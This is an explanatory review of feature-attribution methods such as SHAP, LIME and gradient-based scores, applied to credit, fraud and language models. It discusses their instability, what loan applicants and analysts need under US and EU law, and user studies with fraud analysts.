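The third lender's attributions suggest that a high repayment helped the applicant a lot. In the formula, a higher repayment does help that much if the loan stays the same, but no applicant's repayment rises without the loan changing too. Marginal SHAP produces these attributions by combining this applicant's large loan with other people's smaller repayments. The conditional version gives −1 and −1 for all three lenders, which describes the data well but hides the difference between the formulas. Only the total is the same for every formula and both versions.

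In *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino measured how much correlation between features can distort importance rankings. They simulated data with 50,000 rows and 50 features, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They trained four kinds of model, from linear regression to a neural network, and ranked the features using SHAP, LIME and two global methods. When the features were independent, the rankings almost perfectly matched the true weights. When the features were correlated, with a typical correlation of only about 0.2, the median rank agreement over 500 simulations usually fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and agreement was negative in some runs. Some of the three most important features dropped out of the top ten.

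Cickovic and Serafino conclude that these tools can obscure what drives a model's behaviour, but their test compares the tools' rankings with the weights that generated the data, not with what each model learned. If a random forest splits on loan amount when repayment drives the outcome, a method that ranks loan amount highly describes the forest correctly but scores lower on the test. The experiment is therefore better evidence against using attributions to learn about borrowers than against using them to learn about a model.

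Cickovic and Serafino suggest sorting correlated features into groups, such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status, and reporting one attribution per group. In the example above, the group's attribution would be the −2, which doesn't depend on the formula. But real features are rarely correlated so neatly, and Cickovic and Serafino concede that defining sensible groups can become a research project in itself.

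### Random sampling

SHAP can also give different attributions for the same decision each time it is run. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran KernelSHAP five times on the same trained model and the same cases, each time with a new random sample of 100 past cases to fill in absent features. In their example of a loan applicant whom the model refuses with high confidence, the top three features are credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account and credit history in another.

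Suppose the software filled in absent features from just one of the two past applicants in the earlier example, chosen at random. Half the time it would pick the one who is identical to the refused applicant, and both attributions would be 0. The other half it would pick the one with income 3 and savings 3, and the attributions would be −1.5 for income and −0.5 for savings. The marginal answer, −0.75 and −0.25, is the average of the two. Attributions based on a sample of 100 from a large file also vary with which cases are drawn, but by less. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many past cases.

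The effect of resampling varied widely between datasets. For one type of neural network trained on 45,000 borrowers, two runs had different leading features in 43% of comparisons. Choosing the 100 cases more carefully reduced this to 32%. With the same type of network on two much smaller datasets, a case's usual leading feature came first in about 96% of runs. On those datasets, though, retraining the model with a new random seed generally changed the explanations more than resampling did.

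Hwang and colleagues also measured the distance between the full lists of attributions. By their threshold, it was almost never large, even where the leading feature kept changing. This can happen because many attributions are close together. If two features have attributions of 0.031 and 0.029, a change of 0.002 in each can swap them. Rankings also changed for confident predictions, and in some cases they were less stable than the rankings for less confident ones.

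Replacing the random sample with a fixed summary of the data, made by grouping similar cases into clusters, removed most of the variation between runs but also changed the baseline. For a decision tree trained on the 45,000 borrowers, Hwang and colleagues compared the top three features from each approach with those from SHAP using all the training data. The lists differed by more than the study's threshold in 89% of comparisons for the cluster summary and 6% for random samples. Getting the same answer five times would not show an analyst that it differed from the answer for the full data.

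They recommend running SHAP several times and reporting the spread. This is slow for a whole portfolio, since one run over 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a powerful graphics processor. But that is less than 10 seconds per borrower, so five runs on one disputed refusal would take under a minute.

### How features are encoded

Before a model can use an applicant's details, software has to turn them into numbers. Age, for example, can be entered in years or as a band, and whoever chooses usually isn't thinking about explanations. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested how rounding age into bands affects attributions when the model stays the same.

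The model was a random forest that used 12 features from 1994 census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Patel trained it once, then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band before passing it to the forest. The six conditions used 3, 5 or 10 bands, with either equal widths or equal numbers of people. Patel computed SHAP and LIME attributions for the same 120 people in each condition and compared them with the attributions for exact ages.

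SHAP and LIME both vary between runs, so some change would appear even if banding had no effect. Patel reran both methods on the exact ages with different random seeds and recorded how far the attribution for age moved (the seed-noise floor). Patel counted a change after banding as large if it exceeded 95% of these movements. The table shows the results for SHAP.

| Age bands | Predicted class changed | Large change in age's SHAP value, same class | Median change (percentage points) | Median change ÷ noise floor | Median rank correlation of all features |
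|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 5.8% | 94% | 2.15 | 59 | 0.979 |
| 5, equal width | 1.7% | 73% | 0.33 | 9 | 0.993 |
| 10, equal width | 0.8% | 52% | 0.12 | 3.4 | 1.000 |
| 3, equal numbers | 1.7% | 90% | 0.62 | 17 | 0.993 |
| 5, equal numbers | 3.3% | 85% | 0.36 | 10 | 0.993 |
| 10, equal numbers | 0.8% | 45% | 0.09 | 2.4 | 1.000 |

For between 45% and 94% of people, the SHAP value for age changed substantially but the predicted class stayed the same. The forest's overall accuracy also barely changed, so a developer who checked only the predictions would have seen no problem.

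However, "large" here is relative to a noise floor of only about 0.04 percentage points. In the last row, 45% of people had a large change, but the median change in predicted probability was less than 0.1 percentage points, which would hardly matter to an analyst. The changes of about 2 percentage points with three wide bands could matter.

SHAP worked correctly in all of these conditions. Patel proves that banding age has exactly the same effect on KernelSHAP as explaining the original forest after replacing the person's age and the baseline ages with the midpoints of their bands. With three wide bands, everyone under about 41 is treated as 29, so a 20-year-old would get an accurate explanation of the forest's prediction for a 29-year-old with the same job and education.

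LIME's attribution for age exceeded its noise floor in only two of the six conditions, and in five of the six nobody had a large change without a change of class. This doesn't show that LIME is more reliable, because its attributions for age varied about five times as much between reruns as SHAP's after Patel put them on a common scale, so a real effect would have been harder to detect. SHAP values also have to add up to the output, so they must change whenever it does, while LIME's linear model can absorb a change in output through its constant term.

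The order of the features hardly changed for either method, and the top three usually stayed the same. This looks like the reverse of what Hwang and colleagues found, where the sizes of the attributions seemed stable but the order didn't. The results differ partly because Patel used a much stricter standard for changes in size. The experiments also altered different things, since banding changes one of the 12 features, whereas a new random sample can change the attributions of all of them.

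The experiments suggest that some readings of an attribution deserve more trust than others. An exact amount, such as "age lowered the score by 2.1 points", depends on the baseline and can change with a routine recoding. The sign also depends on the baseline. The refused applicant's attributions, for example, were negative against one reference and positive against another. A claim about the order of features is safer if the gap between them is wider than the changes caused by reruns and reasonable recodings. If those changes are around 0.01, "income mattered more than age" will hold when the attributions are 0.10 and 0.02, but not when they are 0.030 and 0.028. The reliability of a list of the top three features similarly depends on the gap between the third and the fourth.

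Encoding can also make LIME and SHAP use impossible inputs. Patel's forest stores features such as occupation as yes-or-no columns, one for each category. If LIME altered these columns separately, it would create people with two occupations or none, and occupation would get 15 attributions instead of one. Patel avoided this by having both methods treat occupation as a single feature. Drawing each feature independently can still produce unlikely combinations.

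### Language models

A credit model has a fixed list of features and produces a single score, but a large language model takes a prompt of almost any length and generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Anyone attributing a language model's answer must therefore choose what counts as a feature and what counts as the output.

Attributions of the same decision can differ because the features could be tokens, sentences or whole documents. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen et al., 2025) argues that programmers don't reason about a prompt one token at a time. Its method, FeatureSHAP, computes Shapley values for larger parts, such as the task description and each requirement. If a requirement gets almost no credit, the programmer can check whether the model ignored it or would have met it anyway. The same credit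 spread over a dozen word fragments would be much harder to interpret.

The simplest output is the probability of a single token, such as "approve". For a whole answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the software can keep the answer fixed and compute how likely the model was to write it:

$$\log P(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid \text{prompt}, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The alternative is to let the model write a new answer after each change to the prompt and measure how similar the new answer is to the original. Vitale and colleagues describe an earlier method, TokenSHAP, that compares the words in the two answers. But "the loan is approved" and "the loan is not approved" share most of their words, so a deletion that reversed the decision could look unimportant. A language model can also answer the same prompt differently each time, which adds noise. However, comparing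 answers doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, which a commercial provider may not reveal.

Deletion methods work much as they do for other models. The simplest deletes one part of the prompt at a time and records how much less likely the original answer becomes. This can miss duplicated information. Suppose two documents contain the same fact, and the answer has a probability of 0.9 if the prompt includes either document and 0.1 if it includes neither. Deleting only one document leaves the probability at 0.9, so both get an attribution of 0. Shapley values and a linear model fitted to all four combinations of included and deleted documents both give each document 0.4.

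*ContextCite* (2024) fits a linear model to random deletions, much as LIME does. The model's features are the sources in a prompt, and its output is the probability of the original answer. A few sources are often enough to explain a statement, so the method can work with fairly few deletions. *AttriBoT* (2024) instead speeds up one-at-a-time deletion. For example, it can narrow the search to promising groups of sources or use a smaller language model in place of the original, though both shortcuts lose some accuracy.

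Gradient-based methods work on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model first converts the tokens. For a token with embedding $(e_{i1}, \dots, e_{im})$, gradient times input is usually

$$a_i = \sum_{c=1}^{m} e_{ic}\,\frac{\partial \log P(y)}{\partial e_{ic}}$$

where $P(y)$ is the probability of the chosen output token or answer. Integrated Gradients averages these slopes along the line from its baseline. To explain an answer token by token, the software has to repeat the calculation at each step and combine the results, and Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, warn that noise can build up along the way.

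Most tests of faithfulness delete the tokens with the largest attributions and check whether the output changes a lot, or keep only those tokens and check whether it stays the same. Several recent papers introduce a method and report that it ranks first or close to it. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that its method ranked first on all five measures in one comparison. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports that its method gave the most faithful results on three datasets with a version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. In *DMDIntel* (2026), the new method consistently comes first or second when spaces replace the top tokens. These results are weak evidence for any one method, because the researchers who proposed each method also chose the rival methods and the tests.

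*DMDIntel* reports that deleting the words Integrated Gradients ranked highest greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy on a dataset of hateful posts. These words were mostly explicit slurs, and the method tended to miss words that mattered because of their context. An explanation can therefore do well on a deletion test and still be incomplete.

Huang and Chan found a flaw in one type of test, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution. Suppose one method gives four words 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another gives the same words 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Both methods rank the words in the same order, but the first keeps three of the four on average and the second keeps only one. The first will probably preserve the answer better because more of the prompt remains. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's attributions to a power chosen so that every method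 keeps the same share of the words on average. With this correction, their own gradient-based method did well at finding words whose removal changes the output, but no method was consistently best at finding words that are enough to preserve it.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applied four faithfulness tests to six models and cautions that the results depend on how the test deletes a token, for example by masking it or substituting another. This is the same problem as choosing a baseline for SHAP. A language model has seen few prompts with missing tokens, so its response to one may be poor evidence of how it used the deleted token.

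Vitale and colleagues avoided part of this problem by adding text instead of removing it. They inserted irrelevant material into programming prompts, kept only the cases where the model's output stayed the same, and checked whether FeatureSHAP assigned the material any importance. It assigned almost none, and did better than random scores or attributions estimated by a language model. This test is a reasonable minimum standard, but a deletion method should pass it fairly easily, since the researchers had already confirmed that the full prompt produced the same output with or without the added material.

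### What agreement between methods shows

The differences described so far are unintentional, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that people can also deliberately make attributions misleading while barely changing the model's predictions.

When two methods disagree, the question of which is correct may have no answer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that the question usually amounts to asking which assumptions someone prefers. Disagreement indicates an error only when both calculations should give the same number, as when two programs compute marginal SHAP values for the same model, applicant and background cases.

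Agreement is informative if the methods could easily have disagreed. If the gradient and marginal SHAP with several baselines all rank income first, the analyst knows that income's top rank doesn't depend on which of them she chose. Agreement between the gradient and SmoothGrad adds much less, because SmoothGrad with little noise is almost the same calculation. LIME and KernelSHAP can also agree because they both ran the model on similarly unrealistic inputs.

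Even when methods agree perfectly, people can't use their attributions to answer a question that none of the methods addresses. In the one-feature example from the previous section, every complete method attributes −0.8 to the feature, although raising the feature slightly would raise the output.

Developers can also train a model so that explanation methods agree more about it, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. Such a model may be more convenient to work with, but the methods agree partly because it was trained to make them agree.

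## How does explaining a decision to an analyst differ from advising the person it affects?

An analyst who gets conflicting attributions for the same refusal can try another baseline, rerun the software or query the model directly. The applicant usually gets one letter and has to decide what to do next. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) describes people's different reasons for wanting a credit score explained. Developers want to find faults in the model, bank staff want to judge whether to overrule it, and consumers want to know whether to take legal action or how to get a better score.

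| | Analyst | Affected person |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What did the model use, and should it have? | What can I do about this decision? |
| Changes that count | any change to an input, even an impossible one | changes she can make, with their side effects |
| Time | the model as it is today | the model as it will be when she reapplies |
| Cost of a mistake | a wasted investigation, or a fault that goes on harming applicants | months of effort or money, which she loses herself |
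| Available checks | altered inputs, other cases, other methods | her own records, and the result of a new application |

Age shows how much explaining a decision to an analyst differs from advising the applicant. Suppose an attribution shows that age lowered a 24-year-old's score by 8 points. The analyst should look into this because US law permits lenders to use age only in certain credit scoring systems, as mentioned in *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on refusal notices. The analyst can change the age on the application to 40, run the model again, and check whether the model is using age as a stand-in for a short credit history.

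The applicant can't make herself 40, so she can't act on the same number. She may still want to know it, because it could give her grounds for a complaint. If the lender's software removed every feature that applicants can't change, the list would be more useful as advice but much less useful for an audit.

An analyst can also discover a mistaken attribution sooner than an applicant can. If a method wrongly attributes a loan refusal to income, an analyst can test that explanation in an afternoon. An applicant who believes it may spend a year trying to earn more before the lender refuses her again and she learns that it made no difference.

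### What might the affected person want?

Suppose a lender gives one point for each $1,000 of annual income and 7.5 points for each year in the current job, and approves totals of 65 or more. An applicant who earns $45,000 and has been in her job for two years scores 45 + 15 = 60, so the lender refuses her. How much an attribution helps her depends on her aim.

The applicant may want to correct wrong data. If she has been in her job for three years, her score should have been 67.5 and the lender should have approved her. To find the mistake, she needs to see the value the lender used. An attribution might prompt her to check her employment record first, but the attribution would be the same whether the record was right or wrong. How she gets the record corrected can also depend on where it came from. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that a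 borrower refused over rental history has different rights depending on how the lender obtained that history.

The applicant may accept that the data is correct but want to contest the decision, for example by arguing that ten years in the same profession should count for more than two years with one employer. To do this, she needs to know which factors the model actually used, whether or not she could change them. An attribution can serve this purpose fairly well if it is faithful and the lender tells her the baseline, but she can't check the faithfulness or the baseline herself.

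Detecting discrimination is harder. With marginal SHAP, a feature that the model ignores gets zero, so a non-zero attribution for a protected characteristic shows that the model uses it. A zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the characteristic, because the applicant's age, for example, might be worth the same number of points as the average in the baseline. The model might also disadvantage a group without using the protected characteristic. PYMNTS reports that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for such characteristics. Finding this kind of pattern requires comparing outcomes across many applicants, which an analyst or a regulator can do but an applicant with one letter can't.

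In April 2026 the CFPB finalised a rule under which it will no longer use disparate-impact analysis to enforce the main US law against credit discrimination, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The consumer-law organisation NCLC says disparate-impact liability applies to practices that appear neutral but harm people in a protected group. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, and advocacy groups have sued to overturn it. A court could still read the law differently, according to National Law Review's *ECOA’s Safe Harbor*, although lenders who relied on the rule in good faith might escape liability.

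Finally, she may want recourse, meaning a realistic way to get approved. An attribution helps least with this, even for a model as simple as this one. She is 5 points short of the threshold, so eight more months in her job would be enough. But suppose the average applicant has been in the same job for five years, which is worth 37.5 points. SHAP then assigns her length of employment a value of 15 − 37.5 = −22.5, and she might conclude that she needs to stay for three more years. The attribution measures her distance from the average applicant, who is well above the threshold.

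### The hidden assumptions behind a short list of reasons

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, examine what must be true for a short list of features to help the person who receives it. They call such a list a feature-highlighting explanation, because it names a few features and omits the rest. One kind is a counterfactual explanation, such as "Had you earned $5,000 more, we would have approved you". Another is the list of "principal reasons" that US lenders must give when they refuse credit. A lender's list of the features with the largest attributions is also a feature-highlighting explanation.

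Principal reasons justify a decision, so they should include whatever counted most against the applicant, even if she can do nothing about it. A counterfactual explanation is meant to guide her, so it should identify whatever is easiest for her to change. Barocas and colleagues warn that a counterfactual explanation could therefore hide that a decision depended largely on an immutable characteristic such as race, and leave people believing the outcome was within their control.

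A change in one feature may not correspond to an action the applicant can take, because an action can change several features at once. The lender could truthfully tell her that she would have passed with $5,000 more income. But if she takes a new job that pays $8,000 more, her time in the current job resets to zero and her score falls from 60 to 53. To pass straight after changing jobs, she would have to earn $65,000, $20,000 more than she earns now. If she stays in her current job and gets a $2,000 raise after six months, she scores 47 points for income and 18.75 for time in the job. Her total of 65.75 is enough for approval, although the raise is less than half the $5,000 the lender said she needed.

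Barocas and colleagues describe both of these paths for a lender that uses the same two features. The letter is accurate about the model because it describes a change in income with everything else held fixed. But a person can rarely change one feature alone. If the letter doesn't mention length of employment, she has no reason to think that changing jobs is risky. An analyst doesn't need the assumption, since editing the income on a test application leaves the length of employment as it was.

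To find the smallest change that reverses a decision, software has to compare dollars with years, and it usually does so using the spread of each feature in the lender's data. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender for whom a year in the job is equivalent to $5,000 of income, and a competitor for whom it is equivalent to $10,000. Suppose both use the scoring rule above, so the applicant needs either $5,000 more income or eight more months (0.67 years) in the job. The first lender would advise the applicant to stay in the job for eight more months, because it counts $5,000 as a full year. The competitor would advise earning $5,000 more, because it counts that as only half a year.

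Neither scale reflects how hard the changes are for her. Waiting eight months is useless if she needs the money this month, but it may be far easier than extra shifts if she has a small child. Barocas and colleagues argue that the natural scale is how much money, effort or time a change would require of the person, and that this varies too much between people for a lender to work it out automatically.

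Some researchers say that all feature-highlighting explanations rely on a distance between the person's feature values and some reference point, and therefore need a shared scale for the features. SHAP also uses a reference point, but it expresses each feature's contribution in points of the score, so it doesn't have to convert dollars into years. However, those points don't measure how much effort it would take the person to change a feature, and the ranking of features depends on the choice of baseline instead of the choice of scale.

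Advice to a loan applicant should fit the rest of her life and the model the lender will be using when she reapplies. If she is thinking of moving to a job with better health insurance, she probably shouldn't stay in her current one just to improve her chances of getting a loan. She might also prefer to raise her income, even if another change would get her the loan sooner, because a higher income helps with much besides the loan.

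Lenders also retrain their models. If the applicant waits eight months and the lender has meanwhile raised its threshold to 70, the lender will refuse her again even though she did what the letter suggested. Barocas and colleagues discuss a proposal to treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise, which would oblige the lender to approve anyone who makes the stated change, even if the model has changed since. This would move the risk from the applicant to the lender. A typical attribution couldn't work as a promise because it doesn't specify a change that would lead to approval.

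It can also be unclear which way a feature would need to change. A model might learn to score people with two to four years in a job higher than those with five or more. Someone told only that "length of employment" counted against her can't tell whether she has stayed too long or not long enough.

A lender that can't list everything has to choose what to disclose, and it may not choose in the applicant's interest. Its letter to the applicant could mention income, length of employment or both, and each version would be true. Barocas and colleagues are particularly concerned about interest rates. A lender could tell an applicant how to qualify for an expensive loan without mentioning that paying off some debt would get her a cheaper one, and she might not realise that the cheaper loan was possible.

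More disclosure would help, and researchers have recently proposed offering applicants several alternative changes, or an interactive tool for trying them out. But a lender that wants to keep its model secret has a reason to refuse. In the example, an applicant who knows that the lender adds up income and years in the job could recover the whole decision rule from two suggestions. If an extra $5,000 or an extra eight months would each bring her exactly to the threshold, then a year in the job counts as much as $7,500 of income, and the lender requires a total of 65. The same conflict exists with a complicated model, though copying it would take many more suggestions.

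The lender could instead give better advice by learning more about her, including her health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on her privacy to respect her choices. They suggest that lenders should at least disclose how they generate explanations, and that lawmakers should consider a duty to explain in the recipient's interest, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. They also call for research on what people do with explanations.

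The paper makes a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often any of the assumptions fails. It is a separate empirical question how often changing a highlighted feature could reverse a real credit model's decision. Most of the objections are about advice, and an analyst doesn't need features to be changeable, easy to change or compatible with someone's family life. But the lender's freedom to choose what to disclose does matter for audits if an outside auditor sees only what the lender sends.

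### What does US law require?

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give specific principal reasons for refusing credit. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that telling an applicant she failed to achieve a qualifying score isn't enough. The CFPB comment adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

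The comment describes two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons, but doesn't require any particular method. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, either for people who only just passed or for all applicants. The table applies both methods to the refused applicant, using assumed averages of $50,000 in income and two years in the job for people who only just passed, and $52,000 and five years for all applicants.

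| | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 45 | 50 | −5 | 52 | −7 |
| Length of employment | 15 | 15 | 0 | 37.5 | −22.5 |

Income is the only reason under the first comparison, but length of employment is by far the larger reason under the second. Regulation B allows both methods, so two lenders with the same model could legally send her letters with different main reasons.

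These gaps are also exactly her SHAP values with those two groups as the baseline, because the score is a sum of separate parts for each feature. According to Barocas and colleagues, the comparison has been an official option since 1985, long before SHAP existed. So a lender that uses a traditional scorecard and turns the largest negative attributions into named reasons is doing what the comment describes.

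Models whose features interact are harder to explain because an applicant has no separate number of points for each factor. SHAP is one way to extend the calculation to these models, but different versions can put different features in the top four. Under the comment, lenders may use other methods whose results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes, but it gives no way to judge similarity when those two can't be applied. Conditional SHAP is particularly risky because it can give a nonzero attribution to a feature that the model never uses, and the reasons must relate only to factors that the lender scored.

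The law doesn't require advice on what to change. Barocas and colleagues quote the legislative history, in which Congress hoped refused applicants would learn "where and how their credit status is deficient". But under the comment, a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The lender must not leave out a principal reason, so a letter that listed only features the applicant could change would break the rule if a principal reason was something they couldn't change.

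The CFPB had issued two circulars on refusal notices, one about credit decisions based on complex algorithms and one about how to use its sample forms properly. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal isn't necessarily final, because the agency is still reviewing its guidance. But the duty to give accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, not from the circulars. The official comment, which remains in place after the 2026 amendments, makes no exception for complex models.

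### What does EU law require?

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. An Austrian court found that this didn't let her understand how the firm had calculated her score.

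The Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Dun & Bradstreet couldn't refuse simply by claiming a trade secret. If a firm believes an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

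An attribution list would cover part of this, because it identifies data that the model used and gives a measure of each item's influence. But the judgment doesn't mention attribution methods, and a bare list of numbers would have some of the faults of the "equal weighting" answer. The customer would still need to know what the baseline was and how the score led to a refusal. The list would also have to explain the right score. Attributions for the favourable score that the firm sent her could have been perfectly faithful without helping her understand why the phone company turned her down.

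The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, though it didn't require the Austrian court to accept such information. Bauer and colleagues read the suggestion as pointing to counterfactual explanations, from which she could learn what to change. The wording supports the use of counterfactuals better than it supports their use as advice, because it refers to variation in any of the personal data used, which could include her date of birth. Telling her that she would have passed if she were 40 might help her understand and challenge a decision, but it wouldn't give her anything she could change.

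The Court said the right is mainly meant to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. It treated correcting wrong data separately, under the part of Article 15 that lets people see the data itself. The GDPR therefore provides for correction and contestation, but the judgment doesn't establish a duty to offer recourse. Bauer and colleagues also describe the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which requires member states to give applicants the right to get a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment from the lender and to request a review. These rights, too, are meant to help people understand and challenge the decision.

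Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk AI system, such as one used for credit scoring, contributes to a decision that significantly and adversely affects them. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. For a loan decision, an attribution list might help explain the main elements, but it can't show whether an employee reviewed the score, could have overruled it, or applied a different threshold to that type of loan. Article 86 doesn't require the organisation to advise people on what to change. Bauer and colleagues suggest that the article may serve as a safeguard for cases that the GDPR would miss.

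It is unclear when applicants will be able to rely on Article 86. The Act originally set a date of August 2, 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article, reports that the EU's amendments postpone the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for others. The delay may not directly cover Article 86, which is in the Act's chapter on monitoring and market surveillance rather than the chapter that sets those duties. But the right exists only for decisions that involve high-risk systems, so a lender could argue that it has no practical effect until the rules for those systems apply.

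## Do attributions help analysts and developers do their work?

An attribution can match the model perfectly without improving anyone's decisions. To test whether attributions help, researchers have to compare people who see the model's score and an explanation with people who see only the score. If the comparison group has no model at all, the score may account for the whole improvement.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2018 study in which five anaesthetists were better at spotting surgical patients at risk of low blood oxygen when they had a model with SHAP explanations than when they relied on their own knowledge. But nobody saw the model's score without the explanations, so the study does not show whether the explanations helped. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) cites a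 review which found that people given AI with explanations did better than people working alone, but no better than people given AI without them.

### Three analysts and 1,300 card payments

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, made the right comparison by testing real fraud analysts with and without explanations. An online retailer's model scores each payment for fraud risk, and analysts decide whether to accept the payments the model is unsure about. Three professional analysts first reviewed 200 payments with only the transaction data, then 200 with the model's score added, and then 300 with each of three kinds of explanation: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter (software for the Saabas method described earlier). Each explanation showed the six features with the largest attributions, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it.

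| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments declined | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

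Half of the payments in this sample were fraudulent, so random guessing would have been about 50% accurate. Adding the score made the analysts faster but less accurate, and the explanations seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy. Accuracy was 8.7 percentage points higher with SHAP than with the score alone. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the published accuracies and sample sizes, is about 0 to 18 points. Jesus and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between any explanation and the score alone, although Amarasinghe and colleagues later described the gain as significant.

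The analysts also saw the explanations last, after 400 other payments, so practice may explain some of the gain. They normally see far fewer frauds, which may be why they accepted most of the payments and missed at least 64% of the frauds in every condition.

The analysts liked LIME least. Its explanations used only 34 of the model's 111 features, compared with 89 for SHAP. One feature appeared in 90% of LIME's explanations, so citing it couldn't do much to distinguish one payment from another.

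### The same task with real fraud rates and money

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same retailer and the same three analysts, but made it more like the analysts' job. Fraud made up 15% of the payments, the real rate among payments under review. Analysts could pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. Each of the seven conditions had 500 payments, and two of the conditions were placebos. One placebo's "explanation" listed features picked at random, and the other's listed irrelevant facts, such as the seconds on the payment's timestamp or the last two digits of the IP address.

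They also measured results in money, because some mistakes cost the retailer more than others. They valued a legitimate $100 purchase at $400, including $300 of future business from the customer. Declining it costs $80 on average, because the retailer loses half of such purchases and a tenth of the future business. Accepting a fraudulent $100 purchase costs $300. Their measure was the value lost through wrong decisions as a percentage of the value that perfect decisions would have produced.

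| What the analysts saw | Value lost | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Passed to a senior | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| … and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| … and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
| … and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
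| … and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| … and irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

This time the score raised accuracy by about 6 points and saved 28 seconds per payment. About 22 of those seconds come from the 10 minutes added for each payment passed to a senior colleague.

The explanations did not measurably improve the analysts' decisions. Accuracy averaged 82.0% across the three real methods and 82.2% with the score alone, with a rough 95% interval for the difference of about 4 points either way. The value lost did not differ significantly either, even under different assumptions about costs. The placebos did about as well as the real explanations. After adjusting for differences between analysts and for the value of each payment, SHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter by about 14. The order of the conditions probably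 doesn't explain the delay, because practice should have made the analysts faster by then.

However, the study gives stronger evidence against a large gain in accuracy than against a modest gain or loss of money. A few large payments can dominate a measure based on value, and each condition had only about 75 frauds. Analysts caught around 39% of frauds when they saw real explanations and 49% when they saw only the score. That gap would be worrying if it were real, but chance could easily produce it with so few frauds.

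The analysts were most accurate with LIME but also lost the most value. They declined fewer legitimate payments but missed more frauds, and a missed fraud costs nearly four times as much as a declined legitimate payment of the same size. Neither accuracy nor value lost differed significantly from the results with the score alone, but the example shows how an explanation could look helpful when judged by accuracy and still lose the retailer money.

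The analysts felt more confident with explanations. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, compared with 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, and the last two increases were significant. But they still passed about as many payments to senior colleagues. They rated the information in the placebo conditions as worse than the data alone, even though the same data was still on the screen. Yet their decisions were no worse with the placebos, which suggests that they weren't getting much from the real explanations either.

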